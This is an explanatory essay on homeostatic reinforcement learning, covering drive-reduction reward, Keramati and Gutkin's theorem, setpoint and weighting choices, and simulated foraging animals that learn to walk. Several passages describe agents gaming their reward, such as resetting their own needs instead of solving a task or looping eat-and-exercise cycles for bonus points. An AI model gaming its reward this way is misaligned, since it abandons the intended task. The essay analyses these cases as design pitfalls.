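# Homeostatic reward and the cost of choosing setpoints

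## Reward from internal needs, and what a designer still has to choose

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a way of training artificial agents, and a model of how animals learn, in which reward depends on the state of the agent's body. The agent has to regulate a few internal variables, such as energy or temperature, each with a target value called its setpoint. It gains reward when an action moves these variables closer to their setpoints and loses reward when an action moves them away. The approach began as an explanation of why a food pellet is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a sated one. Robot builders later took a practical interest in it because a reward based on the body's needs might save them from writing a new one for every job.

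### Learning from one number

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, which is set by a rule called the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent maximises the long-run sum of rewards, so it will accept a lower reward now for higher ones later. Most algorithms also use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

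This procedure never shows the agent a correct action. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the reward signal to a film critic's verdict, which can be sound even if the critic doesn't know how to make a better film. This lets a designer reward a robot for walking without knowing which torques make it walk, which is the method's strength. It also means that everything the designer cares about has to reach the agent through one number per step.

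The usual solution is a task reward, a reward function that scores one particular job. For walking, designers need to reward more than forward speed, because a robot can move forward while stumbling, rattling its joints or overheating its motors. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 with a reward of twelve terms, each with its own weight. Two terms reward following speed commands, most of the others penalise faults of posture and movement, and one penalises hot motors. The temperature term alone needed a limit of 60 °C, a range of 55 to 65 °C to which readings are clipped, a rate constant and a weight. With a 3 kg load, a robot trained without this term stopped after about 7 minutes with an overheated knee motor, while the robot trained with it walked for more than 26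 minutes, until the battery ran out.

Writing, testing and correcting such a function is known as reward engineering, and much of it is trial and error. Mistakes can be hard to foresee. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Barto's example is King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he had stated it.

### A robot with two needs

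A robot with two internal variables, battery charge and motor temperature, can have conflicting needs. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, created such a conflict for a small real robot by placing its charging station inside a high-temperature region, though their controller did not learn from reward.

Suppose the designer picks setpoints of 80 per cent charge and 40 °C. The robot currently has 60 per cent and 55 °C. A drive function turns all the deviations into one number, which is lowest at the setpoints. A common choice is straight-line distance:

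drive = √((80 − charge)² + (40 − temperature)²)

The deviations are 20 and 15, so the drive is √(400 + 225) = 25. The robot then spends one step on its charger, which raises its charge to 68 per cent and warms the motors slightly, to 56 °C. The deviations are now 12 and 16, and the drive is √(144 + 256) = 20. Drive-reduction reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next, here 25 − 20 = 5. If the robot had rested in the shade instead, its charge would have stayed the same and its motors would have cooled to 49 °C. The drive would then have fallen only to 21.9, for a smaller reward of 3.1.

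Then somebody replaces the thermometer with one that reads in Fahrenheit and converts the setpoint to match. The robot and its surroundings are the same as before.

| One step spent | Charge after | Temperature after | Reward, Celsius | Reward, Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the charger | 68% | 56 °C | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| resting in the shade | 60% | 49 °C | 3.1 | 7.9 |

Resting now wins by a wide margin. The formula treats one point of charge as equal to one degree, so changing the temperature unit changes how much temperature counts relative to charge. Designers can control this with weights, which are multipliers that make one variable count for more than another. Multiplying the squared temperature term by 3.24 has the same effect as the new thermometer. Leaving weights out is also a design choice, because it gives every term a weight of 1.

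The curvature of the drive function, or how steeply drive grows as a deviation grows, also sets how urgent a large deficit is compared with a small one. With plain distance and a single variable, closing 5 points of a deficit gives a reward of 5, whether the deficit is 40 points or 10. With squared distance, the reward is 375 for the 40-point deficit and 75 for the 10-point one. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, leave the exponents in their general formula as free parameters.

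Drive-reduction reward is attractive for safety because a robot cannot collect unlimited reward by repeatedly raising and lowering its drive. The reward equals the decrease in drive, so the robot gains 5 when its drive falls from 25 to 20 and loses 5 if the drive climbs back to 25. The total over any episode cannot exceed the drive at the start.

A cap of this kind protects less than it appears to. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a task reward for reaching the goal, the agents earned drive-reduction reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick up an object and to open or close a door. Metoyer then gave them an extra action that set all three needs to zero. With that action available, agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. Yet on each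 of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more reward than an agent could get by ignoring the goal and relieving its needs. The failure was in what a standard learning algorithm found, so checking the reward formula alone would have missed it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, agents learned to solve the task in every run, but the penalty added another term to the reward.

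### From Cannon to reinforcement learning

Homeostatic reward combines two much older ideas, homeostasis and reinforcement learning. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Claude Bernard argued that a stable internal environment is essential to survival, and in the 1920s Walter Cannon named the process by which the body maintains it homeostasis. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* uses the standard comparison, a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature, compares it with a setpoint and switches on the air conditioning when the two differ. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull turned homeostasis into a theory of motivation, in which a need is a deviation from the body's optimum, a drive turns the need into behaviour, and an outcome is rewarding because it reduces the drive. In the 1950s the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave a more abstract account, in which an organism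 must keep certain essential variables within limits to survive, and behaviour is adaptive when it does so. Reinforcement learning has a separate origin in Edward Thorndike's observation that animals repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Alan Turing sketched a machine version in 1948, and Barto and his student Richard Sutton developed the modern algorithms from the late 1970s onwards.

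Reinforcement learning took the reward as given. Models of homeostasis explained when an animal should be motivated, but had trouble explaining what it then did. Animals eat and drink before any deficit appears, for example, and rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk delivered straight into the stomach, which should relieve hunger just as well. Nor does a setpoint explain how an animal learns which actions will restore it. Keramati and Gutkin listed these difficulties in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and joined the two traditions by writing Hull's drive reduction as a reward formula. They proved that maximising the discounted reward also minimises the discounted deviations from the setpoint.

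### Who supplies the reward?

Homeostatic reward appeals to engineers because the designer no longer has to specify what is rewarding for each task. Yoshida and colleagues object that in standard reinforcement learning the designer decides this in advance. In their view, what is rewarding can come from the body's own needs. Food is good for a hungry agent because of what it does to the agent, and if the food is somewhere else, the agent has a reason to learn to move. An earlier workshop paper, *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021), reports that adaptive behaviour emerged from low-level motor control when the agent optimised the homeostatic objective directly. Setpoints don't have to be a matter of taste either. According to *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), homeostatic parameters "are not arbitrarily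 defined" because the agent's viability depends on them. A robot's battery can go flat and its motors can cut out whatever job it is doing, so one reward might serve for many jobs.

The opposing view is that somebody chose those needs. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), the robot Reachy has thirst, hunger and curiosity as its three homeostatic needs, but it does not drink, so its thirst does not come from its hardware. Metoyer's needs to grasp and to open are steps of the task relabelled as needs. Even when the variable is physical, the hardware may determine only the temperature above which a motor fails. A designer still has to choose an ideal temperature, such as 40 °C, and decide how many degrees are worth a point of charge.

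The first view is strongest when an agent's internal variable measures something that can really break, and weakest when "need" is a label for what the designer wanted done. Its advocates don't claim that the reward formula completes the design. Yoshida and colleagues note that the designer must still define the agent's states and actions and how they change.

All of this is part of the specification cost, which is everything a designer must decide, write down and check before the agent behaves as wanted, whether measured in hours or in hand-set numbers. Whether homeostatic reward removes that work, reduces it or moves it elsewhere depends on seven choices.

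1. Which internal variables does the agent regulate? The example robot tracks charge and temperature but not wear in its joints, so it can grind them down at no cost in reward.

2. Which setpoints? Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of internal regulation for AI, uses a preferred range for each variable instead of a single point. A setpoint is also different from a point of no return. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* gives the case of a body that passes 45 °C and can never recover. The distance formula has no such edge in it.

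3. Which drive function and weights? The example formula treats a motor at 25 °C as exactly as bad as one at 55 °C, which is absurd for most motors. Candia-Rivera allows a lopsided penalty for this reason, and gives each variable its own weight.

4. Which body dynamics? These are the rules by which the internal variables change with time, with action and with what the agent consumes. On a real robot physics supplies them. In a simulator someone has to write them, and Qian and colleagues needed a thermal model in which neighbouring motors heat one another.

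5. Which sensors? A robot that cannot read its own charge cannot learn that the charger is worth more at 20 per cent than at 75.

6. Which surroundings? Put the charger beside the robot and it has little reason to walk. Put it across the room, and the same reward function may produce walking.

7. Which reward terms come on top? Candia-Rivera's general formula subtracts the homeostatic cost, times a constant, from an ordinary task reward. The hope is that success at the task then cannot make up for internal damage, but subtraction does not guarantee this. If the task pays enough, the agent still comes out ahead by overheating.

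The seventh choice is hard to avoid, because a robot whose needs are met has no further reason to do anything useful. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), one simulated agent used energy slowly enough that it could have explored freely. Its reward depended only on homeostasis, and it stayed close to the charging stations, where it could recharge as soon as its energy dropped. A designer who wants the floor cleaned has to reward cleaning directly or arrange the robot's world so that it gets energy by cleaning.

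## The Keramati and Gutkin model of animal reward

The reward formula in the charging example comes from Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 theory of animal reward, which they developed further in the 2014 paper *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They assumed that an animal's basic aim is a stable body and asked what its brain should treat as reward. Their theorem linking reward to small deviations from the setpoint is the strongest formal argument for homeostatic reward, but a designer cannot use it to choose a setpoint or a drive function.

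### Reward as a fall in drive

In the model, a list of numbers H describes the animal's body, with one number for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. A matching list H* holds the setpoints. The drive D(H) is the distance from H to H*, with two free exponents that control its curvature. Eating or drinking changes the body by an amount K, so the new state is H + K and the reward is

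r = D(H) − D(H + K)

A food pellet that takes a full rat past its setpoint therefore has a negative reward.

Keramati and Gutkin cite a 2006 robot motivation system that already rewarded an agent for a fall in drive, and a 1994 model that punished an agent whenever its internal variables left a safe zone. They added an explicit definition of drive as a function of the body's state, which let them prove things about it.

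Digestion takes hours, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. The animal therefore has to estimate K before the food has had any effect. According to the plain-language digest of *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the model assumes that animals can guess what an outcome will do to their bodies, and that they find a behaviour rewarding if they expect it to bring the body closer to its ideal state. They base the guess on taste and smell. This explains why the rats would not run for milk delivered straight into the stomach, since they taste nothing and so estimate K as zero. Saccharin is the opposite case, because it tastes sweet but has no calories. The theorem holds only if the estimates are right on average.

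Because reward depends on the body's state, the animal has to learn what to do in each combination of body state and surroundings. Keramati and Gutkin concede that there are too many combinations for a simple learner to handle in practice. They suggest exploiting the redundancy among many of them, since the location of food does not depend on how hungry the animal is.

Habits are harder to adjust, because a habitual learner stores a value for each action but not the outcome that the value came from. Keramati and Gutkin propose that when the animal's needs change, it multiplies all its stored values by the new drive divided by the old one. A rat that has become hungrier would then work harder for water as well as for food. They prove that this shortcut is exact only if every deficit has changed by the same factor.

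### The theorem and its proof

Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. Take any path that ends at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. The discounted reward along it is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and the discounted deviation is

S = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice in R. For example, D₁ appears as −D₁ at the end of the first step and as +γD₁ at the start of the second, which adds up to −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ contributes −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

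R = D₀ − (1 − γ)S

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive as long as γ is below 1, so the path with the most reward is the one with the least deviation.

The table checks this for two three-step paths that start at a drive of 10 and end at the setpoint, with γ = 0.9.

| Path | Drive | Rewards | Discounted reward R | Discounted deviation S | 10 − 0.1 × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10, 4, 2, 0 | 6, 2, 2 | 9.42 | 5.8 | 9.42 |
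| Detour | 10, 14, 6, 0 | −4, 8, 6 | 8.06 | 19.4 | 8.06 |

The published proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint. If a path stops elsewhere after w steps, at a drive of D_w, the formula for R has one more term, −γ^w × D_w. As long as the drive stays bounded, this term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, so the result also holds for an agent that goes on living without ever settling exactly at its setpoint.

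The theorem is about the best possible policy, which a learning algorithm may still fail to find. Most of Metoyer's agents failed to find it once they could reset their own needs.

### Why the agent has to discount

With no discounting, γ is 1, so the factor 1 − γ is zero and the deviation drops out of the formula. Both paths in the table then earn 10, although the detour took the drive up to 14. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an hour-long hill walk between a drop-off point and a pick-up point, in which height stands for drive. A walker who discounts does best to go down early and stay at the bottom for as long as possible, but one who does not discount gains nothing by doing so, because the climb back up to the pick-up point cancels the extra descent.

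One step of their explanation is wrong as worded. They write that without discounting, the summed height depends only on the two end points, but that is true of the summed changes in height. The summed height itself depends on the route. The undiscounted deviations in the table add up to 6 for the direct path and 20 for the detour. If the agent's reward at each step were minus its drive, it would prefer the direct path even without discounting. Discounting is necessary here because the reward depends on changes in drive and not on the drive itself.

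Keramati and Gutkin offered the result as a reason why animals discount the future at all. In the peer reviews that eLife published with *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, one reviewer objected that the argument solves a problem that arises only within Keramati and Gutkin's own formalism. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin agreed that there were other intuitive reasons and withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

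How close γ is to 1 also matters. At γ = 0.99 the two paths yield total rewards of 9.94 and 9.80, so the agent has only a slight reason to avoid the detour. An immediate deviation that lasts one step lowers the total by 1 − γ times its size, while one that lasts forever lowers it by its full size. At γ = 0.99, a one-step deviation of 100 therefore lowers the total by 1, while a permanent deviation of 2 lowers it by 2. That may be reasonable for a body that can recover from anything, but the same reviewer pointed out that real bodies cannot, although the mathematics allows body temperature to reach 45 °C and come back down.

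Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation in which an agent with no prior knowledge starts 30 units from its setpoint and moves one unit at a time. A long run in the wrong direction is unlikely because each further step halves its probability, and because an agent that has moved away from the setpoint once has learned that doing so is punishing. In a million trials, one agent never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

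This is only modestly reassuring. The agents stayed within bounds because they moved in small steps and could always turn back. They had no information about where a lethal limit might lie, and at least one would have died if the limit had been 50 units.

### The drive function is the objective

The proof does not depend on the value of H* or the shape of D. The theorem holds for a setpoint of 45 °C as well as for one of 37 °C, and an agent with a setpoint of 45 °C would learn the best way to overheat. A reviewer made a related complaint in the second round of review. Keramati and Gutkin wrote that they had proved reward-seeking to be equivalent to physiological stability, but the reviewer thought they had assumed this equivalence when they defined drive as distance from the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding the words "Within this framework" to the claim in the abstract.

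A result about reward shaping clarifies the designer's part in this. Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn, such as a small reward for each step towards a goal. The agent may learn to collect these extra rewards and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, and a move from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Adding these rewards never changes which policies are best, and no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every environment.

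Now let the potential be minus the drive. If D is the drive before a step and D′ the drive after it, the shaping reward is D − γD′, which is almost the same as drive-reduction reward. Separating the two gives

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

On the first step of the detour, for instance, the reward of −4 consists of a shaping reward of −2.6 and a penalty of 1.4. The shaping reward doesn't affect which policy is best. The penalty is proportional to the drive, and multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the best policy either. So an agent with drive-reduction reward has the same best policy as an agent that simply loses D′ points at every step. Yoshida and colleagues mention in their 2025 review that earlier work had connected homeostatic reward with shaping.

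Whoever writes the drive function therefore sets the agent's objective. The drive-reduction formula only rewards the agent for reducing that drive, so it cannot correct a badly chosen one.

The shaping part can still make learning faster or slower. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied learners that keep Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. Given the same experiences, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose estimates started out higher by the potential Φ. If Φ is the negative of drive, each estimate starts out lower by the current drive. This equals the total penalty the agent would receive if its present deviation lasted forever. In effect, the agent starts by assuming that its condition will stay the same, and then learns how its actions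 change it.

This is a sensible first guess, and it fits the finding in Yoshida and colleagues' 2021 workshop paper that rewards based on the difference in drive performed best of those tested. But it will not help in every case. Wiewiora warns that when estimates start below their true values, an agent may need exponentially many steps to reach a goal for the first time.

Some changes to the drive function, such as doubling it everywhere, leave the best policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that do this. Changing the curvature is generally not one of them, as an example from the 2011 paper shows. A cue warns an animal that its temperature is about to fall, and the animal can shiver beforehand to warm up. After the cold has passed, its temperature returns to normal. Keramati and Gutkin report that, with a discount factor just below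 1, the animal does best to raise its temperature beforehand by half of the coming fall.

Suppose the fall is 2 °C. An animal that shivers is first 1 °C too warm and then 1 °C too cold, while one that does nothing is 2 °C too cold. With squared drive, the total is 2 for the animal that shivers and 4 for the one that doesn't, so shivering is better. With plain distance, the total is 2 for both, and discounting makes shivering slightly worse because part of its deviation comes earlier. The theorem holds for both drive functions, but preparing for the cold is worthwhile only with the squared one.

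*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes agents whose best strategy is sometimes to stock up on one resource before foraging for another. Changing the setpoint in the same environment could abruptly switch these agents from one kind of behaviour to another.

### Learned tolerance to ethanol

The 2014 paper tests the theory on an experiment from 1980. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. Once a day, the experimenters gave rats a distinctive cue, injected them with ethanol, and measured their temperature four times over the next two hours. On the first day the temperature dropped sharply, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simple thermostat could not do this,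 because there is no deviation to correct when the cue comes.

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent observes the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. Ethanol follows an hour later in either case. The value of each choice is the sum of discounted drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Warming first takes the body above its setpoint, which is punishing, but then offsets much of the larger temperature drop that ethanol causes. The agents learned to choose warming, and the drop, averaged over 500 agents, shrank from trial to trial. When the ethanol stopped, the warming response pushed the temperature above the setpoint. Both results match those in the rats.

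In this simulation, the agent learns only to choose between two options. Keramati and Gutkin supplied the setpoint, the course of the temperature after ethanol, and the size and timing of the warming response. The simulation shows that drive-reduction reward can lead to preparation for a need that has not yet arisen, which Hull's original theory could not explain. It is weaker evidence about the exact temperatures, because the supplied curves produce them.

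The theory also implies that an animal should be able to learn any action that prevents a deviation, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. Researchers could test this on new data. Keramati and Gutkin contrast their theory with predictive homeostasis, or allostasis, in which they take such preparation to be purely reflexive.

### A bonus that works like a moved setpoint

When Keramati and Gutkin first submitted the paper, eLife's editors pointed out that people and many animals do things that are plainly bad for homeostasis, such as overeating and taking drugs. The authors then added a model of overeating. They assumed that very tasty food, full of fat, sugar or salt, brings an extra reward T that does not depend on the animal's needs:

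r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

For one variable with squared drive, the effect of T has a simple form. The reward for eating a portion of size K is

(H − H*)² − (H + K − H*)² + T = −2K(H − H*) − K² + T

Raising the setpoint H* by x adds 2Kx to this reward. A bonus of T therefore has the same effect on eating as raising the setpoint by T/(2K).

With a setpoint of 50, portions of size 1 and a bonus of 4, the setpoint should in effect rise by 4/(2 × 1) = 2, to 52. The rewards for eating one more portion confirm this.

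| Energy level before eating | Setpoint 50, no bonus | Setpoint 50, bonus of 4 | Setpoint 52, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 51 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 52 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

The agent stops eating at 50 without the bonus and at 52 with it. Larger portions reduce the effect, so with portions of size 2, the same bonus would move the setpoint by only 1. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents that started 50 units below their setpoint and had normal food ate until they reached it. With tasty food of the same nutritional content, they ate more in total and settled above the setpoint. Agents that could choose between the two foods preferred the tasty one and also settled above the setpoint.

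The same formula also describes an agent that has no bonus and keeps the original setpoint, but senses its energy level as T/(2K) lower than it is. An observer who saw only what the agent ate could not tell whether the cause was a bonus, a high setpoint or a faulty sensor.

The equivalence depends on squaring the distance from the setpoint. Under squared drive, each extra portion raises the drive by more than the last, so a bonus leads to only slight overeating. With plain distance, each portion beyond the setpoint raises the drive by 1 and brings a bonus of 4. The net reward is 3 at every level, so the agent never has a reason to stop eating. If the bonus were smaller than 1, the agent would not overeat at all.

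The equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot choose how much energy it burns. If it can exercise at will, then with the bonus it gets a reward of 3 for eating a portion at level 50 and another 1 for burning that portion off, so it can repeat the round trip indefinitely and gain 4 each time. With the setpoint moved to 52, it gains 3 by eating and loses 3 by exercising. Drive-reduction reward alone rules out loops that produce a net reward, but adding the bonus makes them possible again.

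Adding a reward term on top of a robot's drive can therefore amount to changing a setpoint. A designer might give a robot a small bonus each time it docks with its charger, hoping it will learn to dock sooner. With squared drive, the robot will charge past 80 per cent, even though that is still the setpoint in the code. If it can also drain its battery at will, it may learn to do so in order to dock again.

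### What the reviewers objected to

eLife rejected the first version of the paper. After an appeal it allowed the authors to resubmit, and it later published both rounds of reviews and replies with *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Two of the first-round reviewers objected to the free parameters, for different reasons.

One reviewer wrote as the originator of the free energy principle, a rival theory in which organisms act to avoid states that are improbable for them. The reviewer argued that arbitrary parameters, such as the discount factor and the exponents of the drive function, undermine Keramati and Gutkin's model as a normative theory, which explains behaviour as the best way of achieving some objective. The reviewer's reason was that different parameters make different behaviour optimal. In Bayesian accounts, the reviewer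 said, the right amount of discounting follows from how unpredictable the outcomes are.

Another reviewer doubted that the theory was falsifiable. The numerical results seemed to this reviewer to come from "fine tuning of unconstrained parameters". The reviewer asked for quantitative predictions, or at least evidence that a model fitted to one data set could reproduce another without further fitting.

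Keramati and Gutkin replied that they expected the parameter values to differ because their data came from different species. Within each dataset, they had fitted the parameters to one part and tested them on the next. For ethanol, they set the values using the eight training days, then reproduced the data from the days without ethanol and the day it returned.

The other dataset came from thirsty pigeons that pecked a key for water. Birds that got the water by mouth learned to peck, then slowed down as their thirst eased, while birds that got it directly into the stomach never learned. Keramati and Gutkin fitted their parameters to this result. In further experiments, where some of the water went in by mouth and some through a tube, the point at which the birds stopped depended only on the total amount of water. The model reproduced this with the same parameter values. Keramati and Gutkin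 added that the main patterns hold over a wide range of parameter values, and they listed five predictions for future experiments. One is that if each lever press suddenly yields an eighth of the usual dose, an animal should press in a short burst before settling at a new rate.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of fine-tuning, though the tests were not demanding. Once an agent has learned to warm up at the cue, its temperature must rise above normal when the ethanol is missing, whatever the parameter values. The simulated birds stop at the same total because only the water that enters the body changes their thirst. These results support the model's structure but do little to show that the fitted parameter values are right.

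The reply does not answer the objection about normative status. Success on new data could show that a curve describes rats well, but not that rats ought to have that curve. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set the exponents and the setpoint. They also propose interpreting drive as surprise, so a state has high drive if the species is rarely in it. But to do this, they choose a probability distribution whose shape already contains the drive function.

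The difference matters more to an engineer than to a biologist. A biologist can find a rat's temperature setpoint by measuring its body temperature, and can estimate the curvature of its drive from how hard it works for food. Someone building a new robot has no animal to measure, so they must choose these parameters themselves, and the theorem holds even if they choose badly.

Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable, and they call extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge. In 2011 they had also warned against applying it carelessly to money. Yoshida and colleagues, including Gutkin, are more hopeful in their 2025 review. They cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as setpoints, and recent evidence that the brain regulates social contact in much the same way as food and water. If the proposal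 about money is right, people choose some of their own setpoints, and the model needs a further account of how they do it.

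## Four-legged agents that learn to walk in order to eat

The designer still has to choose the drive function, but homeostatic reward would save work if a short drive function could produce behaviour that otherwise needs many separate rewards. The best evidence for this comes from simulated animals that learn to walk because they need food. Yoshida and colleagues reported early results in a 2021 workshop paper. *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same four researchers later built two benchmark environments and extended the method to agents with vision.

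### A body with two nutrients

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) fully specify one such animal in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. They used it to study how animals balance their diets, and took two of its reward settings from the 2021 paper. The animal has a torso and four legs, and the agent moves it by setting the torque at eight joints 20 times a second. It lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, and eats a ball when its torso comes close enough.

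The agent regulates two internal nutrient levels, red and blue, each with a setpoint of 0. Both fall by 0.00015 at every step, and eating a ball raises the nutrient of the same colour by 0.1. The agent dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1. If it starts at its setpoints and never eats, it starves after about five and a half minutes of simulated time. To hold both levels steady, it has to eat one ball of each colour every 33 seconds.

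The main part of the reward is drive reduction with squared distance, multiplied by 100:

drive = red² + blue²

reward = 100 × (drive before the step − drive after it)

The agent gains 9 points for eating a blue ball when its blue nutrient level is −0.5, and 1 point when the level is −0.1. At the setpoint, it loses 1 point for eating the same ball. It also receives small penalties for tilting its torso and for using torque.

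An untrained agent moves its joints more or less at random, so it eats only when it happens to reach a ball of food. The learning algorithm then makes the movements that came before the meal more likely. Yoshida and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common method that improves a policy through many small changes. They ran 500 rounds of training with up to 300,000 steps in each, for a total of at most 150 million steps, or 87 days of simulated time. By the end, the agents walked to their food, and those with the simplest metabolism chose the colour of food they were short of.

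### How a body can "outsource" a reward

In the 2021 paper, Yoshida and colleagues claim that the complexity of the reward definition is "outsourced" to the coupled dynamics of the body and its environment. The reward can then stay simple while the behaviour becomes complicated.

In the two-nutrient animal, both nutrients keep falling, and only food raises them. The food is elsewhere, so the animal has to travel, which it can do only by coordinating eight joints. It also has to turn, because the next ball may lie behind it. The food comes in two colours, so the animal has to notice which nutrient is lower. It has to stop eating when it is full, because more food would then raise its drive. A designer who used task rewards might write a term for each of these skills and then spend weeks balancing the terms. Here one formula covers them all, because each skill helps to keep the two nutrients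 near 0.

Walking is the most impressive skill in that chain, but many homeostatic agents don't have to learn it. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that, like the four-legged animal, had to keep two resources near their setpoints, but its walking and running were ready-made actions that moved it a fixed distance across a plane. It had to learn where to go, whereas the four-legged animal also had to learn how to move.

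The agent walks to get nutrients. The two small penalties cannot explain the walking, because an agent that only minimized them would keep its torso level, apply no torque, and never go anywhere. The torque penalty discourages walking, and the posture penalty neither encourages nor discourages it.

"Outsourced" slightly overstates the reduction in design work, because in a simulator the designer also builds the body and its surroundings. The designer chose how fast the animal's nutrient levels would fall and required it to touch food to eat. If the food had dropped onto the animal from above, the same reward would have produced an animal that lies still. The reduction is clearest when the body and its surroundings already exist, or when the designer would have to build them for any reward.

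A later grant report, *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2024), describes agents in an open-ended simulated world that gathered food and also built shelters that kept them safe. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* argues more generally that agents can keep acquiring new behaviours from bodily information and motivation alone. A designer might not think to reward building shelters, but agents can learn to do it only if the designer has given their world dangers to hide from and materials to build with.

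### Which reward keeps the body stable?

The 2024 study in *Neural Networks* confirmed the 2021 result that the difference in drive works best among several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies. This matters to designers because several formulas look equally reasonable on paper.

An obvious alternative to drive-reduction reward is to subtract the drive itself at every step. The two rewards have the same best policy if the agent lives forever, but their best policies can differ if it can die. Suppose an agent is bad at finding food, so its drive stays at 0.25, and it dies if its drive reaches 1. If it loses points equal to its drive at every step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it loses 0.25/0.01 = 25 points over a long life. If it can find a way to die within ten steps, it loses at most 10. Dying is the better policy because the losses stop when the episode ends.

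With drive-reduction reward, the same agent loses nothing while its drive stays at 0.25 and about 0.7 on the way to a drive of 1, so staying alive is now better. This is because paths that end away from the setpoint incur an extra term equal to the whole discounted penalty for staying at the final drive forever. The agent is therefore penalized for its fatal condition as if it had to live with it permanently, although the reward has no explicit penalty for death. This probably explains only part of the good results, since the difference reward can also speed up learning.

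According to Laurencon and colleagues, a simple food-capture reward did not lead to homeostatic behaviour in the 2021 experiments. The two-nutrient body shows why. If every ball is worth 1 point, a full animal has as much reason to eat as a starving one, and about ten surplus balls of one colour are enough to kill it. An agent that planned far ahead might hold back to live and eat more later. But the body takes 667 steps to use up one ball, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a point that far in the future is worth about a thousandth of a point now.

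The designer could repair the food-capture reward by rewarding captures only when the animal is hungry. That would require a threshold for each colour, and probably a larger reward for a starving animal than for a slightly hungry one. The designer would then have written a drive function piece by piece. The strongest evidence that homeostatic reward saves the designer work is that the shorter, plain food reward fails even with the same body, field and sensors.

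### A standard walking reward, term by term

Researchers usually use a task reward to teach simulated four-legged bodies to walk. The best-known of these bodies is the Ant, a benchmark robot with eight joints. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation lists four terms in the robot's default reward. In the table, "squared" means the sum of the squares of the numbers.

| What the reward covers | Ant, per step | Two-nutrient animal, per step |
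|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | plus the speed in metres per second | no term |
| Staying in a healthy state | plus 1 | no term |
| Effort | minus 0.5 × squared torques | minus 0.0005 × squared torques |
| Hard contacts | minus 0.0005 × squared contact forces | no term |
| Posture | no term | minus 0.005 × squared tilt |
| Nutrients | no term | plus 100 × the fall in drive |

By a simple count, homeostatic reward removes one of four terms. Both bodies also need limits that end an episode. The Ant's episode ends when its torso is below 0.2 metres or above 1 metre, and the other animal's ends when a nutrient leaves its range.

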